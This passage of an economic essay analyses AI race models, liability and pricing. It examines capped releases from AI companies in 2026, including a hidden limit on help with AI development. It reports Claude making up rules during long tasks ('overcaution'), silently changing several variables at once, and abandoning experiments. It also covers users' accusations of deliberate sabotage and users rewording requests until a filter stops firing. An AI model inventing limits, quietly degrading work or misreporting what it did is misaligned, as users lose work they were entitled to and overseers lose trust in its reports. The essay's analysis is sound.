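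Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite, that information makes the race more dangerous. With two hostile teams and µ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows anyone's capability, 33% if each team knows its own and 42% if each also knows the other's. The two results are compatible because they concern different information. Armstrong's teams learn how close the competition is and choose only once, so they can see when taking less care would benefit them. Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn whether the other is holding back, and can respond. Published benchmark scores give rivals the first, dangerous kind of information and a visible cap like Fable 5's fallback gives them the second, useful kind, but companies tend to announce both on the same day.

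### Ordinary accidents

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies ordinary AI accidents and leaves out catastrophes. It models one provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to run a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice, the agency, not the provider, suffers the fines or lost reputation. The provider decides how much to spend on safety and bargains over its fee with each agency. The agencies can then add their own safety training before they compete for customers.

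Competition leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the whole industry's profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from the others. The provider has a weaker motive because it gains from safety only through its fee, and bargaining leaves it with just part of the value that its spending creates. It may therefore spend less on safety than its customers would collectively be willing to pay for.

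In Tsoy's model, a provider invests less in safety if it charges the usual per-token price than if it charges a flat fee for access. A per-token fee raises the cost of every sale, so an agency sells less, uses the model less and loses ground to its competitors. Each dollar of that fee costs the agency more than a dollar in profit, which limits how much the provider can charge. A flat fee doesn't change the agency's output, so the provider can capture more of the value of safety. By Tsoy's formulas, a provider that charges two nearly identical agencies by the token earns about three-quarters of what it would earn from a flat fee, before its own spending on safety. With a great many such agencies, it earns about half.

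Tsoy finds that higher fines and minimum safety standards both increase spending on safety, though very strict standards may drive the provider out of the market or lead firms not to use AI. The results are similar when the provider is also liable. This supports using liability in ordinary cases, since it doesn't seem to matter much whom the law holds liable first.

However, the model supports the case for safer products more than the case for weaker ones. Tsoy assumes that extra safety training never makes the AI less useful, whereas a cap on its abilities does so by definition. In the model, the harm also falls on the firms that use the AI, which have a strong reason to complain to their supplier, while a third party, such as a neighbour whose computer gets hacked, has no part in the negotiation.

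### Two conclusions from the same premises

Some people conclude from the race argument that caps will fail, because somebody will sell the stronger model and a company that holds back only gives up its place. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* describes the usual reply when people ask why AI companies don't stop: if we don't build it, they will.

Others accept nearly all of this and conclude that the law should change companies' incentives. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that drug makers don't race to sell untested medicines because approval rules, liability and insurance make them pay for their failures, while AI companies face much less of this pressure. The comparison is useful but slightly overstates the role of liability. A bad drug usually harms the patient who took it, so doctors and patients already have a strong preference for drugs that have proved safe. Buyers of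 a hacking tool don't have the same reason to prefer a safer one, because the victim is someone else.

The two camps accept the same game but disagree about how large L will be. The pessimists expect L to stay below 15 because courts are slow and rivals may be abroad, while the optimists think legislatures can push it higher.

A legislature can also require the cap directly. If both sellers have to keep it, neither can end up with 35 while the other gets 65, and at L = 10 each is better off by 10 than if both removed it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to explain why AI executives call for regulation while spending billions on the race. The executives may sincerely want rules, for the selfish reason that rules would relieve the pressure on every company at once.

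Such a rule has to cover what companies compete on. Gan tried making every lab devote 25% of its computing power to safety, up from 5%, with no limit on research. The labs responded by competing harder, raising research's share from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe fell only from 75% to 54%. A law that demanded more testing but left companies free to sell whatever passed might also reduce risk less than hoped.

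Legislation can lower L too. In April 2026, OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would protect developers of frontier models from liability for the largest disasters. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes a Wired report that the protection would apply when a model was used to kill or badly injure at least 100 people, or to destroy at least $1 billion of property, unless the developer caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic supported a different bill, SB 3261, which would require published safety plans and incident reports and make developers liable for serious harm to children. Experts told Fortune (2026) that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass.

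In the two-seller game, a shield like this removes the part of L that comes from disasters, except where a company has been reckless. Neither a careful company nor a merely adequate one would then owe anything after a catastrophe. The shield would do the least damage if courts treated removing a well-known cap as reckless, but nobody can be sure in advance that they would.

### Sellers with less to lose from a cap

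The game assumes that the two sellers are identical, but real sellers differ. Suppose one company gains an extra 10 from keeping its cap, because the cap attracts recruits and cautious customers from outside the contested market. At L = 8, if its rival has no cap, this company earns 45 with its cap and would earn 42 without it. The rival, which gets no such benefit, earns 57 without a cap and would earn 50 with one. One capped and one uncapped seller can therefore coexist indefinitely, so the prediction that competition removes every cap is too strong.

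If half the agents on the market run on capped models, there should be fewer accidents, such as agents getting into other people's systems by mistake. The caps do less to prevent deliberate misuse, because a criminal can switch to an uncapped model. They prevent much misuse only while the capped seller's model can do something that no other seller's model can.

A cap is easiest to accept for a company with the best model, since it can weaken that model in one field and still have the best one for most buyers. A company that has fallen behind has no lead to give up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that, in a simplified race, participants who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. Players also responded to what their opponent had just done. Volunteers in a game may not behave like company boards, but the finding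 fits the models of AI races and suggests watching the second and third companies in a field rather than the leader.

Caps also differ in cost, which is perhaps the best reason to doubt that competition must remove them. The 15 in the game is only an illustration. Refusing to help design a bioweapon might cost a seller 1, because hardly any honest customer would notice, so an expected liability of 2 would be enough to preserve the cap. Similarly, in the formula from Armstrong and colleagues, teams choose complete safety whenever µ is at least en, that is, when talent matters so much more than corner-cutting that taking risks hardly improves a team's chances.

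Narrow caps with few false positives cost a developer little. With Fable 5's broad biology filters, Anthropic was asking all biologists to accept a weaker model, and a competitor could reasonably hope to win them over. Better filters would lower the 15, just as stricter courts would raise L. But they can't make a cap on general ability cheap, because such a cap removes what every customer is paying for.

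### Sellers who cannot pay

A more basic weakness of liability is that a company can't lose more than it has. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* cites the legal economist Steven Shavell's point that parties ignore any liability beyond their assets, and applies it to young AI companies with little money, which lawyers call judgment-proof.

Suppose an uncapped model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs 10,000, and its seller gains 15 by removing the cap. The expected harm is 100, but a seller with assets of 500 can lose no more than that, so its expected liability is only 5 and it removes the cap. It would keep the cap only if its assets exceeded 1,500. If the danger were instead a 10% chance of an accident costing 1,000, the expected harm would still be 100, but the same seller's expected liability would be 50, and it would keep the cap. Liability can therefore deter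 sellers from risking moderate, fairly frequent accidents but not rare disasters, even when the expected harm is the same. Many of the abilities that developers cap, such as help with biological weapons, carry a risk of rare disasters.

The weakness also favours competitors with little to lose in court. A company as rich as Google or Meta could lose a great deal, while a startup selling a similar model couldn't. If only the rich company's L is above 15, it keeps its cap and gets 35, and the startup takes the rest of the market. A developer in another country, or one that gives its model's weights away and has few assets within a court's reach, may also have little to lose. A startup that expects to fail unless it catches up has even less reason to worry about a lawsuit.

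Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, adds other reasons a developer may underestimate its stake in avoiding disaster. It may expect a government bailout, its founders may be overconfident, and it bears only part of the damage that an AI version of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident would do to the industry's reputation. Trout expects ordinary market pressure to work best for accidents that hurt a product's buyers and worst for catastrophes that hurt outsiders.

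Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, proposes that governments require the largest developers to insure against catastrophes. Developers would then pay regular premiums instead of facing a small chance of bankruptcy. A seller required to hold 5,000 of cover against the 1% disaster would owe a fair premium of about 50 for an uncapped model, whatever its own assets were. Removing the cap would gain it 15, so it would keep the cap if the insurer charged at least 15 less for a capped model.

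## What happened when AI companies released deliberately weaker models in 2026

The two-seller game used a made-up number, 15 of its 50, for what a company loses if it alone caps its model. Anthropic's 2026 releases better show what real customers will tolerate. Four of the models it put on general sale between April and November each had a different kind of cap.

| Release | Price per million tokens (input / output) | What Anthropic limited | Method |
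|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, April | $5 / $25 | Hacking | Training against the skill, plus filters |
| Fable 5, June | $10 / $50 | Hacking, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development | Fallback to Opus 4.8, and at first a hidden limit on AI development |
| Opus 5, July | $5 / $25 | Hacking | No training on cyber tasks, plus filters |
| Fable 5.2, November | $8 / $40 | Hacking, biology, some AI-research skills | Fallback to Opus models, plus a trained-in cap on the research skills |

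### Opus 4.7

Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April because its capabilities had increased so much. The company wanted to test new cyber safeguards on a less capable model before relying on them for a stronger one, so it gave Opus 4.7 filters that blocked high-risk requests, in addition to the experimental training to reduce its cyber skills. Security professionals could apply for looser restrictions through a new Cyber Verification Program.

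Most buyers had little reason to object, because Opus 4.7 did better than Opus 4.6 on a range of benchmarks at the same price per token. Security professionals, however, ran into filters that the older model did not have. Anthropic mentioned the training experiment only in a parenthesis, so customers could hardly tell what they were missing. Sales of Opus 4.7 therefore can't show whether people would accept a cap on a model's capabilities if they knew about it.

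### Fable 5's visible limits

Fable 5 was a fairer test because Anthropic told customers on the day of release that they would sometimes get Opus 4.8 instead. It also charged twice as much for Fable 5 as for Opus 4.8, which The Decoder lists at $5 and $25.

Anthropic said it imposed the cap mainly because models of this class could make cyberattacks much cheaper and had become good at biology tasks it had not explicitly trained them to do. In Anthropic's tests, they beat specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a step in designing gene therapies. The same skill could help somebody design a dangerous virus. The company admitted that its biology filter was too broad and said it preferred an early release to precise filters.

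Customers could easily tolerate fallback because Fable 5 was so far ahead. With fallback switched on, it led a general index of ability run by the testing company Artificial Analysis by four points. According to *Behold Mythos!*, the fallback model, Opus 4.8, ranked second, so customers whose requests fell back still got an answer from the second-best model in the ranking. A company with a smaller lead or a worse fallback model could not count on the same tolerance.

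Reviewers mostly recommended Fable 5 but complained about the filters. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz thought it was clearly the best model, but gave the restrictions and the 30-day data retention as reasons someone might not use it. He called the range of blocked biology questions "sometimes comically" broad. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but found the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

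False positives were worst for people whose legitimate work resembles an attack. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the developer who blogs as paddo (2026) recalls that security incident responders at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, found in July that AI guardrails could not distinguish defenders from attackers. False positives also affected independent testers. Most of them connected their software directly to Fable 5, so they received only a refusal when a question was flagged, as *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains. They had to choose between sending the question to Opus 4.8 and counting it as a failure, so different testers could publish different scores for the same model.

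Users may not notice a cap in operation even if the company has announced it. When Fable 5 returned in July after a government export order had taken it off the market, many users were convinced that Anthropic had made it dumber. The testing firm BridgeBench reran its tests and found that the model was the same, but that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had promised to tell users about every fallback, but in Claude Code the notice appeared in a separate log entry, so someone who read only the answer could easily miss it.

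### The hidden limit on AI development

The hidden limit on help with developing frontier language models caused the most anger. Within hours of the release on 9 June, critics were sharing the paragraph about it from Fable 5's 319-page system card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's examples of the affected work, which include designing AI chips and building the systems that train a model across many machines.

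Anthropic listed three ways it could weaken the model's answers: altering the user's prompt, pushing the model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it ran (a steering vector), or retraining a small number of its weights. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* quotes the company's estimate that this affected 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Anthropic's launch announcement described the other filters at length but didn't mention this safeguard.

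Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models "in an under the table fashion". *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that safety experts who usually side with Anthropic joined the criticism. On 10 June, the day after the launch, the company said it would make the limit visible. A spokesperson told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff," and apologised.

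In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic also explained the tradeoff it had faced. Users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. The company said it could target an invisible one more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives.

Users complained most about hidden limits and false positives, and it is hard for anyone selling a capped product to fix both. Someone who sees a notice each time the filter fires can reword the request until the notice stops appearing. To prevent that, the seller has to block similar requests, including harmless ones. Anthropic warned of more false positives when it made the limit visible.

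Even so, hiding the limit was probably the worse choice commercially. A visible filter, even if it had to be ten times as broad, would affect only about 0.3% of traffic, and all other users would know they were unaffected. With a hidden limit, no user can be sure of that. One developer wrote online that their team did no work on building language models but had still stopped trusting Fable 5 with anything beyond quick prototypes, because a bad answer might be a secret downgrade.

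Some critics still objected to who was being limited, and by whom, even when the limits were visible. Willison welcomed the change but said it would be much better to drop the whole category.

### The charge that Anthropic was protecting itself

Anthropic, which sells AI models, was restricting its customers' ability to build them. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, wrote that the hidden limit greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety "has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". mkotlikov pointed out in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* that Anthropic had built its models from the open internet, while its terms forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that the limit would also hold back people developing AI for cancer or Alzheimer's research.

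Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic uses its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else who tries, so the frontier still advances and power becomes more concentrated. His claim about the frontier seems too strong. If the limit works, fewer companies get the extra speed, and the field as a whole should advance more slowly than if they all had it. His point about power is hard to answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reports an estimate by the evaluation group METR that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. A speedup that large is a good reason to worry about spreading the ability, but it also gives a company an incentive to keep the ability to itself.

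Anthropic's stated reason was the danger of AI accelerating its own development. But it also wrote that building competing models with Claude already broke its terms of service, and that enforcing this through the model would avoid "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". Its developer documentation, as described in *Claude als Saboteur?* (Cornelißen, 2026), similarly defines the blocked category as requests that could help someone develop competing AI models, though harmless machine-learning work can also trigger it. If danger were Anthropic's only concern, it would presumably have defined the category by danger rather than by competition.

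The November version of Anthropic's limit partly answers Howard. The cap is trained into the model, and Mythos 5.2 shares that underlying model, so vetted customers get no more help than the public. Anthropic's own researchers would get no more help either if they used that model, but outsiders can't check whether the company keeps a version trained without the cap.

In *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, the writer Drew Breunig (2026) thinks Anthropic is sincerely worried about the pace of AI and may also be acting anti-competitively. That seems right, and it makes the research limits poor evidence of a market for safety. Limits that slow down rivals earn back some of their cost whether or not they make anybody safer, and without any customer, insurer or regulator paying for them.

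### How long the cyber cap lasted

With Opus 5 in July, Anthropic relied more on the gap in the model's training and less on filters. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* said the result answered some, but not all, of the complaints about Fable. The cheaper Opus 5 beat Fable 5 in most of the comparisons in Buntz's *Claude Opus 5 outscores Fable 5 on 8 of 13 benchmarks* (2026), but Anthropic judged that it was not more capable overall.

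Some of the wins may reflect Fable 5's filters more than its ability, because on at least two of Anthropic's benchmarks Fable 5 scored zero on every task where a safeguard intervened. This gives sellers a reason to limit the model's abilities directly instead of relying on filters, since customers are much less likely to notice a missing skill than an interruption.

Anthropic loosened the filters when it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. It said the cyber filters now blocked 60% fewer harmless requests and the biology filters fired 85% less often on harmless questions. It also let all customers use the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Requests to write attacks, test systems by breaking into them or analyse compiled programs still went to Opus 4.8.

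Anthropic's own results for Fable 5.1 directly show how much the remaining filters reduce performance. The company ran Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the unfiltered version of the same model, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks in subjects such as physics simulation, computer-aided design and formal proofs. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, about a twelfth lower. Anthropic attributed the difference to tasks in which its cyber safeguards had intervened, although paddo points out that none of the tasks are about cybersecurity.

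That figure is rough. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so if the two runs were independent, the 5.1-point gap is less than twice its own standard error. Customers could also accept the loss, since Fable 5.1 still scored higher than Opus 5 (52.3%) and the original Fable 5 (42%).

The trained-in part of the cyber cap lasted about two months. Anthropic had released Opus 5 without cyber training, and at the start of September it reported that Mythos 5.1 was substantially better than Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber tests. Later that month, it released Opus 5.5, which belonged to the same cheaper line of models as Opus 5. With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5 outscored the restricted Mythos 5.1 by 67.6% to 61.7% on CyScenarioBench and by 81.3% to 78.3% on a test of rediscovering known vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic. These scores don't directly show whether Opus 5.5 had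 also caught up at turning vulnerabilities into working attacks, which had been Opus 5's main weakness.

Anthropic may have started training the Opus models on cyber tasks again, or general progress may have improved their hacking skills, as it had with Opus 5. Either way, filters now provide the protection that leaving out cyber training used to provide. A school that bought Opus 5 in July because it was bad at hacking would, after one upgrade, have had a model that was good at it, with only a classifier to block that use.

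Some limits on access lasted longer than others. Anthropic kept Mythos-class models off general sale for about two months. For another three months, it stopped the public from using them to search source code for vulnerabilities. The block on writing attacks has lasted longest and was still in place for Fable 5.2 in November. Ordinary customers also have the least reason to complain about that block.

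Anthropic has also relaxed conditions other than caps. By November, it was letting eligible customers use Fable 5.2 without the 30-day data retention, and was preparing a system that would monitor data stored on the customer's own computers. Customers have not made Anthropic abandon its limits, but the company has steadily narrowed those that got in the way of ordinary business.

### Fable 5.2's announced cap

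In November, Anthropic again capped a model's research skills, this time announcing the cap at launch. While training Fable 5.2, the company limited progress in the abilities that could most directly speed up AI development, including optimising kernels (the low-level programs that run on AI chips) and improving the architecture of large language models. Fable 5.2 performs about as well as Opus 5.5 on this work. Anthropic said that programming, hardware development and ordinary machine-learning research were unaffected, and that it did not alter these abilities while the model was in use. Requests on a few topics, such as kernels for certain unusual chips, visibly fall back to Opus 5.

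Fable 5.2 reached the top of the general rankings despite its cap. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives it 65 points and first place among 74 models. The test included the default fallback, so the score is for the capped product. In *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, Franzen (2026) counts 13 of 15 measures in Anthropic's own comparison on which one of the two models led. General rankings are a good guide for most buyers, who lose very little to the cap, but a bad one for someone who needs the capped skill. Breunig notes that Fable 5.2 does worse than GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, on a benchmark of AI development.

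Because Anthropic announced the cap, buyers can take it into account. Cornelißen advises developers working on kernels or model architectures not to pay extra for Fable 5.2, since Opus 5.5 should be about as good for half the price. Most people have little need for Fable 5.2 anyway. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, keeps Opus 5.5 as his default and uses Fable for unusually long or difficult tasks. Anthropic gives customers similar advice.

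### The complaints of sabotage

On 24 November, two weeks after the launch, users on X began accusing Claude of deliberately ruining their machine-learning projects. The accusations spread three days later, when a developer who posts as Astropulse wrote that he had been sceptical and had checked his own project. He compared a model that Claude had been training for 24,000 steps with one that Google's Gemini Neon had trained for only 4,000. He then had Gemini audit his other projects, and its output described "active decisions" to slow his tools down. A Hacker News thread about the accusations got more than 600 points. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026), the complaints covered a range of uses, including AI research.

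Edwin Arbus, an Anthropic employee, replied on X on 28 November that the company had not trained Claude to sabotage anything, and that people were sharing screenshots of the outdated system card from June. He admitted that the hidden limit had been a mistake and pointed out that the company had announced the cap on Fable 5.2. He thought many of the reports looked like "overcaution", in which Claude makes up rules during a long task and then keeps following them. He said Opus 5.5 does this too, even though it was trained without those changes.

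Some facts support the accusers. Anthropic secretly weakened answers in June, and the November cap reduces Claude's ability in part of the field they work in. The boundary of that part is unclear, so the cap could affect work that a user considers ordinary machine learning. *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026) also reports that Mythos 5.2 gave up without running an experiment 63% of the time in Anthropic's own research tests. That would be maddening for a paying customer, but it is easy to notice when a model stops, and the accusation was that Claude carries on and deliberately does the work badly.

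There is little evidence for that. Breunig had seen screenshots and anecdotes, but no full records of a session and no experiment that others could repeat. He had run into similar trouble himself on an unfamiliar research project, where Claude kept changing several things at once without saying so until he gave it written instructions to change one variable at a time. GPT and GLM models did the same, and so did models whose guardrails other people had removed, which suggests that the cause is not a safety measure. Questioning the model afterwards doesn't help, because it will usually apologise even for a good decision.

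Astropulse's comparison can't settle the matter, because Claude and Gemini may have made different choices, and a competing model did the audit. Comparing Fable 5.2 with Opus 5.5 would be more useful. If Anthropic has described the cap correctly, the two should be about equally good at kernels and architectures. If Fable 5.2 did clearly worse than the cheaper Opus 5.5 over many runs of the same jobs, that would support the accusation. Cornelißen found no independent investigation.

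For a seller, the most discouraging part may be how long the blame lasted. The hidden limit was in place for about two days in June and affected very few people, but more than five months later, people were still blaming it for projects that had gone wrong. An openly announced cap gave them a new reason to do so.

### Vetted access

Sellers can recover some of the value of a capped skill by supplying it to approved customers. Anthropic began doing this in April with a small group of partners using Mythos Preview. By September it had enrolled the first participants in a Life Sciences Verification Program, which it ran with the US government and opened only to American organisations. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic invites any organisation with a beneficial use in cybersecurity or biomedicine to apply. The cyber programme now extends down to Sonnet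 5.5, one tier below Opus, presumably because that model too has skills worth restricting.

A restricted-access version doesn't always satisfy the people it is for. paddo cites a single anecdote from a Hacker News user who claimed to be in the cyber programme but still found Fable unusable for writing rules to detect attacks. Anthropic also offers a code scanner, Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.1 and is available to all of its large business customers without vetting. They receive a list of the weaknesses in their own code but can't give the model instructions. This gives defenders much of the benefit of the restricted cyber skills without a general-purpose hacking tool, and a company can charge for it.

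OpenAI also has a dedicated cybersecurity model, GPT-6 Cyber. Anthropic compares it with Mythos, not Fable, and reports CyScenarioBench scores of 61% for GPT-6 Cyber and 76.3% for Mythos 5.2, though the two scores come from different sets of tasks.

Google announced its best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, on 28 October, but gave access only to selected cybersecurity defenders, through a programme called Fairwind. Other developers could use a different model, Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic had used the same blunter method of restricting access in April. Google's choice of first users suggests that it was worried about hacking, although companies also stagger releases for other reasons.

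A company loses far more sales by holding back a whole model than by filtering it, because customers with no interest in hacking can't buy it either. Google's Carbon was still in limited release on 9 November, when Anthropic put Fable 5.2 on general sale. Artificial Analysis gave Carbon 59 points, six fewer than Fable 5.2, so customers who wanted the strongest general model had no reason to wait for Carbon.

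## What model prices and sales say about demand for weaker models

Customers often buy weaker AI models. Tunguz (2026), a venture capitalist, calculated in August that 84% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies' models, went to models below the state of the art. Price is a simpler explanation for this than safety, because the six models that carried most of the traffic cost about 2.5% as much as Fable 5. The 84% share therefore doesn't show that there is a large market for capability caps.

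### What each tier costs

The table gives list prices in late 2026 from Anthropic's *Pricing*, OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* and DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*. DeepSeek is a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights. Each pair of figures is the price in dollars per million input tokens and per million output tokens.

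| Developer | Top tier | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fable 5.2: 8 / 40 | Opus 5.5: 4 / 20 | Sonnet 5.5: 2 / 10 | Haiku 5.5: 0.10 / 0.50 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra: 8 / 40 | GPT-6.2 Sol: 2 / 10 | GPT-6.1 Terra: 1 / 5 | GPT-6 Luna: 0.10 / 0.50 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon: 4 / 20 | Gemini 4 Neon: 3 / 15 | Gemini 4 Hydrogen: 1.50 / 7.50 | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite: 0.30 / 2.50 |
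| DeepSeek (off-peak; double at peak hours) | V4-Pro: 0.66 / 1.98 | V4-Flash: 0.22 / 0.66 | – | – |

At both Anthropic and OpenAI, the cheapest model costs an eightieth as much as the dearest.

Small models cost less to run because they do less arithmetic. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chips fetch the weights in use from memory and multiply them by numbers that represent the text so far. This takes roughly two operations per weight. A model with fewer weights needs fewer chips, and each chip can serve more customers.

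According to PromptCost's *DeepSeek V4 Released April 2026*, DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them for each token, while V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. Flash therefore does about 27% as much arithmetic per token, and its files take up less than a fifth of the space. DeepSeek charges a third as much for Flash, which these differences can explain without a safety motive.

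Prices don't follow costs exactly, though. When DeepSeek launched the two models in April, Flash's input tokens cost a twelfth as much as Pro's. Anyone can host a model with open weights, and one host, Doubleword, sells Flash's output for $0.18 per million tokens, about a quarter of DeepSeek's own off-peak price. Outsiders can't make this comparison for closed models. Anthropic did not disclose the size of Opus 5, as *Claude Debuts Another Opus* notes, so they can't tell how much of the price gap between Anthropic's tiers is cost and how much is markup.

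### Damaged goods

A seller can also profit from a damaged good, a weaker product that costs as much to make as the full one. Deneckere and McAfee found many examples in *Damaged Goods* (1996).

In 1991, Intel released the 486SX, a 486DX processor with the floating-point unit, the circuit for fast arithmetic on fractions, switched off. Word processors and databases hardly used that unit, but engineers' design software ran much faster with it, so engineers had a reason to pay for the DX. IBM sold a LaserPrinter E that was nearly identical to its ordinary LaserPrinter, except that IBM had slowed it from ten pages a minute to five.

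*Pricing Damaged Goods* (McAfee, 2007) describes an even closer parallel to Fable 5, whose filters hide a skill. Sharp sold a DVD player that could play European discs, but hid the necessary button under the remote control's plastic cover. Enthusiasts found that they could reach the button by cutting a hole in the cover.

A made-up example shows why a seller can profit from damaging its product. Suppose a model costs nothing to run and has 100 possible buyers. Ten are professionals who value the full model at 100 and a capped version at 60. The other 90 are ordinary buyers who rarely need the missing skill, so they value the full model at 40 and the capped one at 38.

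If the company sells only the full model, its best price is 40. Everyone buys, and it earns 4,000. (At a price of 100, only the professionals would buy, and it would earn 1,000.)

Now suppose the company adds the capped version at 38. The ordinary buyers take it. A professional could also buy it and come out 22 ahead, so the company can charge at most 78 for the full model, which leaves the professional equally well off. The company earns 780 from the professionals and 3,420 from everyone else. The total of 4,200 is 200 more than it made before, so adding the capped version is profitable even without a safety motive.

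The professionals pay for this, losing 380 between them, while the ordinary buyers get a slightly worse product at a slightly lower price. But a damaged good can also leave everybody at least as well off, as Deneckere and McAfee noted. If there were only 12 ordinary buyers instead of 90, a company selling one version would charge 100 and price them out. Adding the capped version would raise its income from 1,000 to 1,236, cut the professionals' price to 78 and let the ordinary buyers in.

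McAfee proved that selling a damaged version never raises profit when every buyer values it at the same proportion of the full one. In the example, the capped model is worth 95% of the full one to ordinary buyers and 60% to professionals. If it were worth 60% to both, the company would have to charge 24 for it and 64 for the full model, and would earn only 2,800.

A cap on hacking ability closely fits McAfee's conditions for a damaged good. A law firm would lose almost nothing, while a security firm would lose the skill it wanted to buy, so an AI company with no interest in safety might choose that cap anyway. A cap on general ability is less likely to be a damaged good, because it would affect every customer, probably in more similar proportions.

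McAfee also assumes that the seller has market power. If the full version costs no more to make than the damaged one, rivals in a competitive market would sell the full version to everyone, and nobody would buy the damaged one. An AI company can therefore use a cap this way only while its model is well ahead of its rivals' models or its customers find it hard to leave.

### What uncapped access costs

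Anthropic charges the same for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, as it did for the earlier versions, and separates the two groups of buyers by vetting rather than price. If Fable 5.2 were a damaged good, Mythos 5.2 should cost more.

In the example, a company that vetted the professionals and charged everyone 38 would earn 3,800. That is 400 less than it could earn by charging the professionals more, and 200 less than by selling everyone the full model. So the equal prices are fairly good evidence that Anthropic did not create Fable's cap to get more money from security firms. The company has to gain something else that is worth the lost income, such as avoiding lawsuits or preventing an attack.

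Prices and sales are poor evidence of what customers want, since most buyers of Fable can't get Mythos at any price. The vetted customers may be willing to pay far more than they do, as the professionals in the example would, but Anthropic hasn't asked them to. Large customers can also negotiate discounts from these list prices.

Other companies' prices for less restricted models vary more. The table compares each price with that of the nearest ordinary model, again in dollars per million input and output tokens.

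| Ordinary model | Price | Less restricted or specialist version | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 8 / 40 | Mythos 5.2 | 8 / 40 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4 / 20 | Gemini 4 Argon Cyber Permissive | 4 / 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 / 20 | GPT-5.6 Cyber | 12.50 / 75 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 / 50 | GPT-6 Cyber | 20 / 100 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 / 50 | GPT-6 Rosalind (life sciences) | 10 / 50 |

OpenAI's cyber prices look more like Intel's. In September, OpenAI charged three to four times as much for GPT-5.6 Cyber as for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it now charges twice as much for GPT-6 Cyber as for GPT-6 Astra. A specialised model may need extra training and has few customers to share the expense, so these prices don't prove that OpenAI weakened its ordinary models to charge more for the cyber ones. OpenAI also doesn't always charge extra for vetted access. Approved defenders at Daybreak Blue, the lower of its two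 access levels, pay ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol rates, and OpenAI has cut the price of GPT-6 Rosalind from one and a half times that of GPT-6 Astra to the same price.

None of the three companies in the table charges extra for the capped version, and where prices differ, the version with fewer limits costs more.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do charge extra for one restriction that adds nothing to what a model can do. They charge 10% more to keep processing in a particular region, which is the United States at Anthropic and a choice of regions at OpenAI and Google. Part of that presumably covers the cost of setting aside local computers. But three competitors would be unlikely to all offer the option if nobody bought it, so some customers do pay for a limit. This limit protects their own data or helps them comply with their own regulator's rules.

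### What customers buy

OpenRouter has the most detailed public data on which models people use. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed 100 trillion tokens of its traffic. The researchers work at OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Tunguz (2025) quotes their finding that even drastic differences in cost did not fully shift demand. Models with open weights were 10 to 100 times cheaper, yet their share stayed at around 22% to 25% for most of the year.

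That changed in 2026. In a later count by Tunguz, open-weight models had 69.1% of the traffic that he could classify as open or closed. The developers using them presumably wanted low prices. They were not looking for a firm limit on what the model could do, since users can retrain an open-weight model and remove its safeguards.

The market appears to prefer cheap, weaker models when measured by tokens, but their share of spending is smaller. Codesota's *OpenRouter trends* (2026) multiplied each company's April traffic by its average price. Anthropic, one of the most expensive sellers, had 12.3% of the tokens but 46.3% of the spending, so its average token cost about six times as much as everybody else's.

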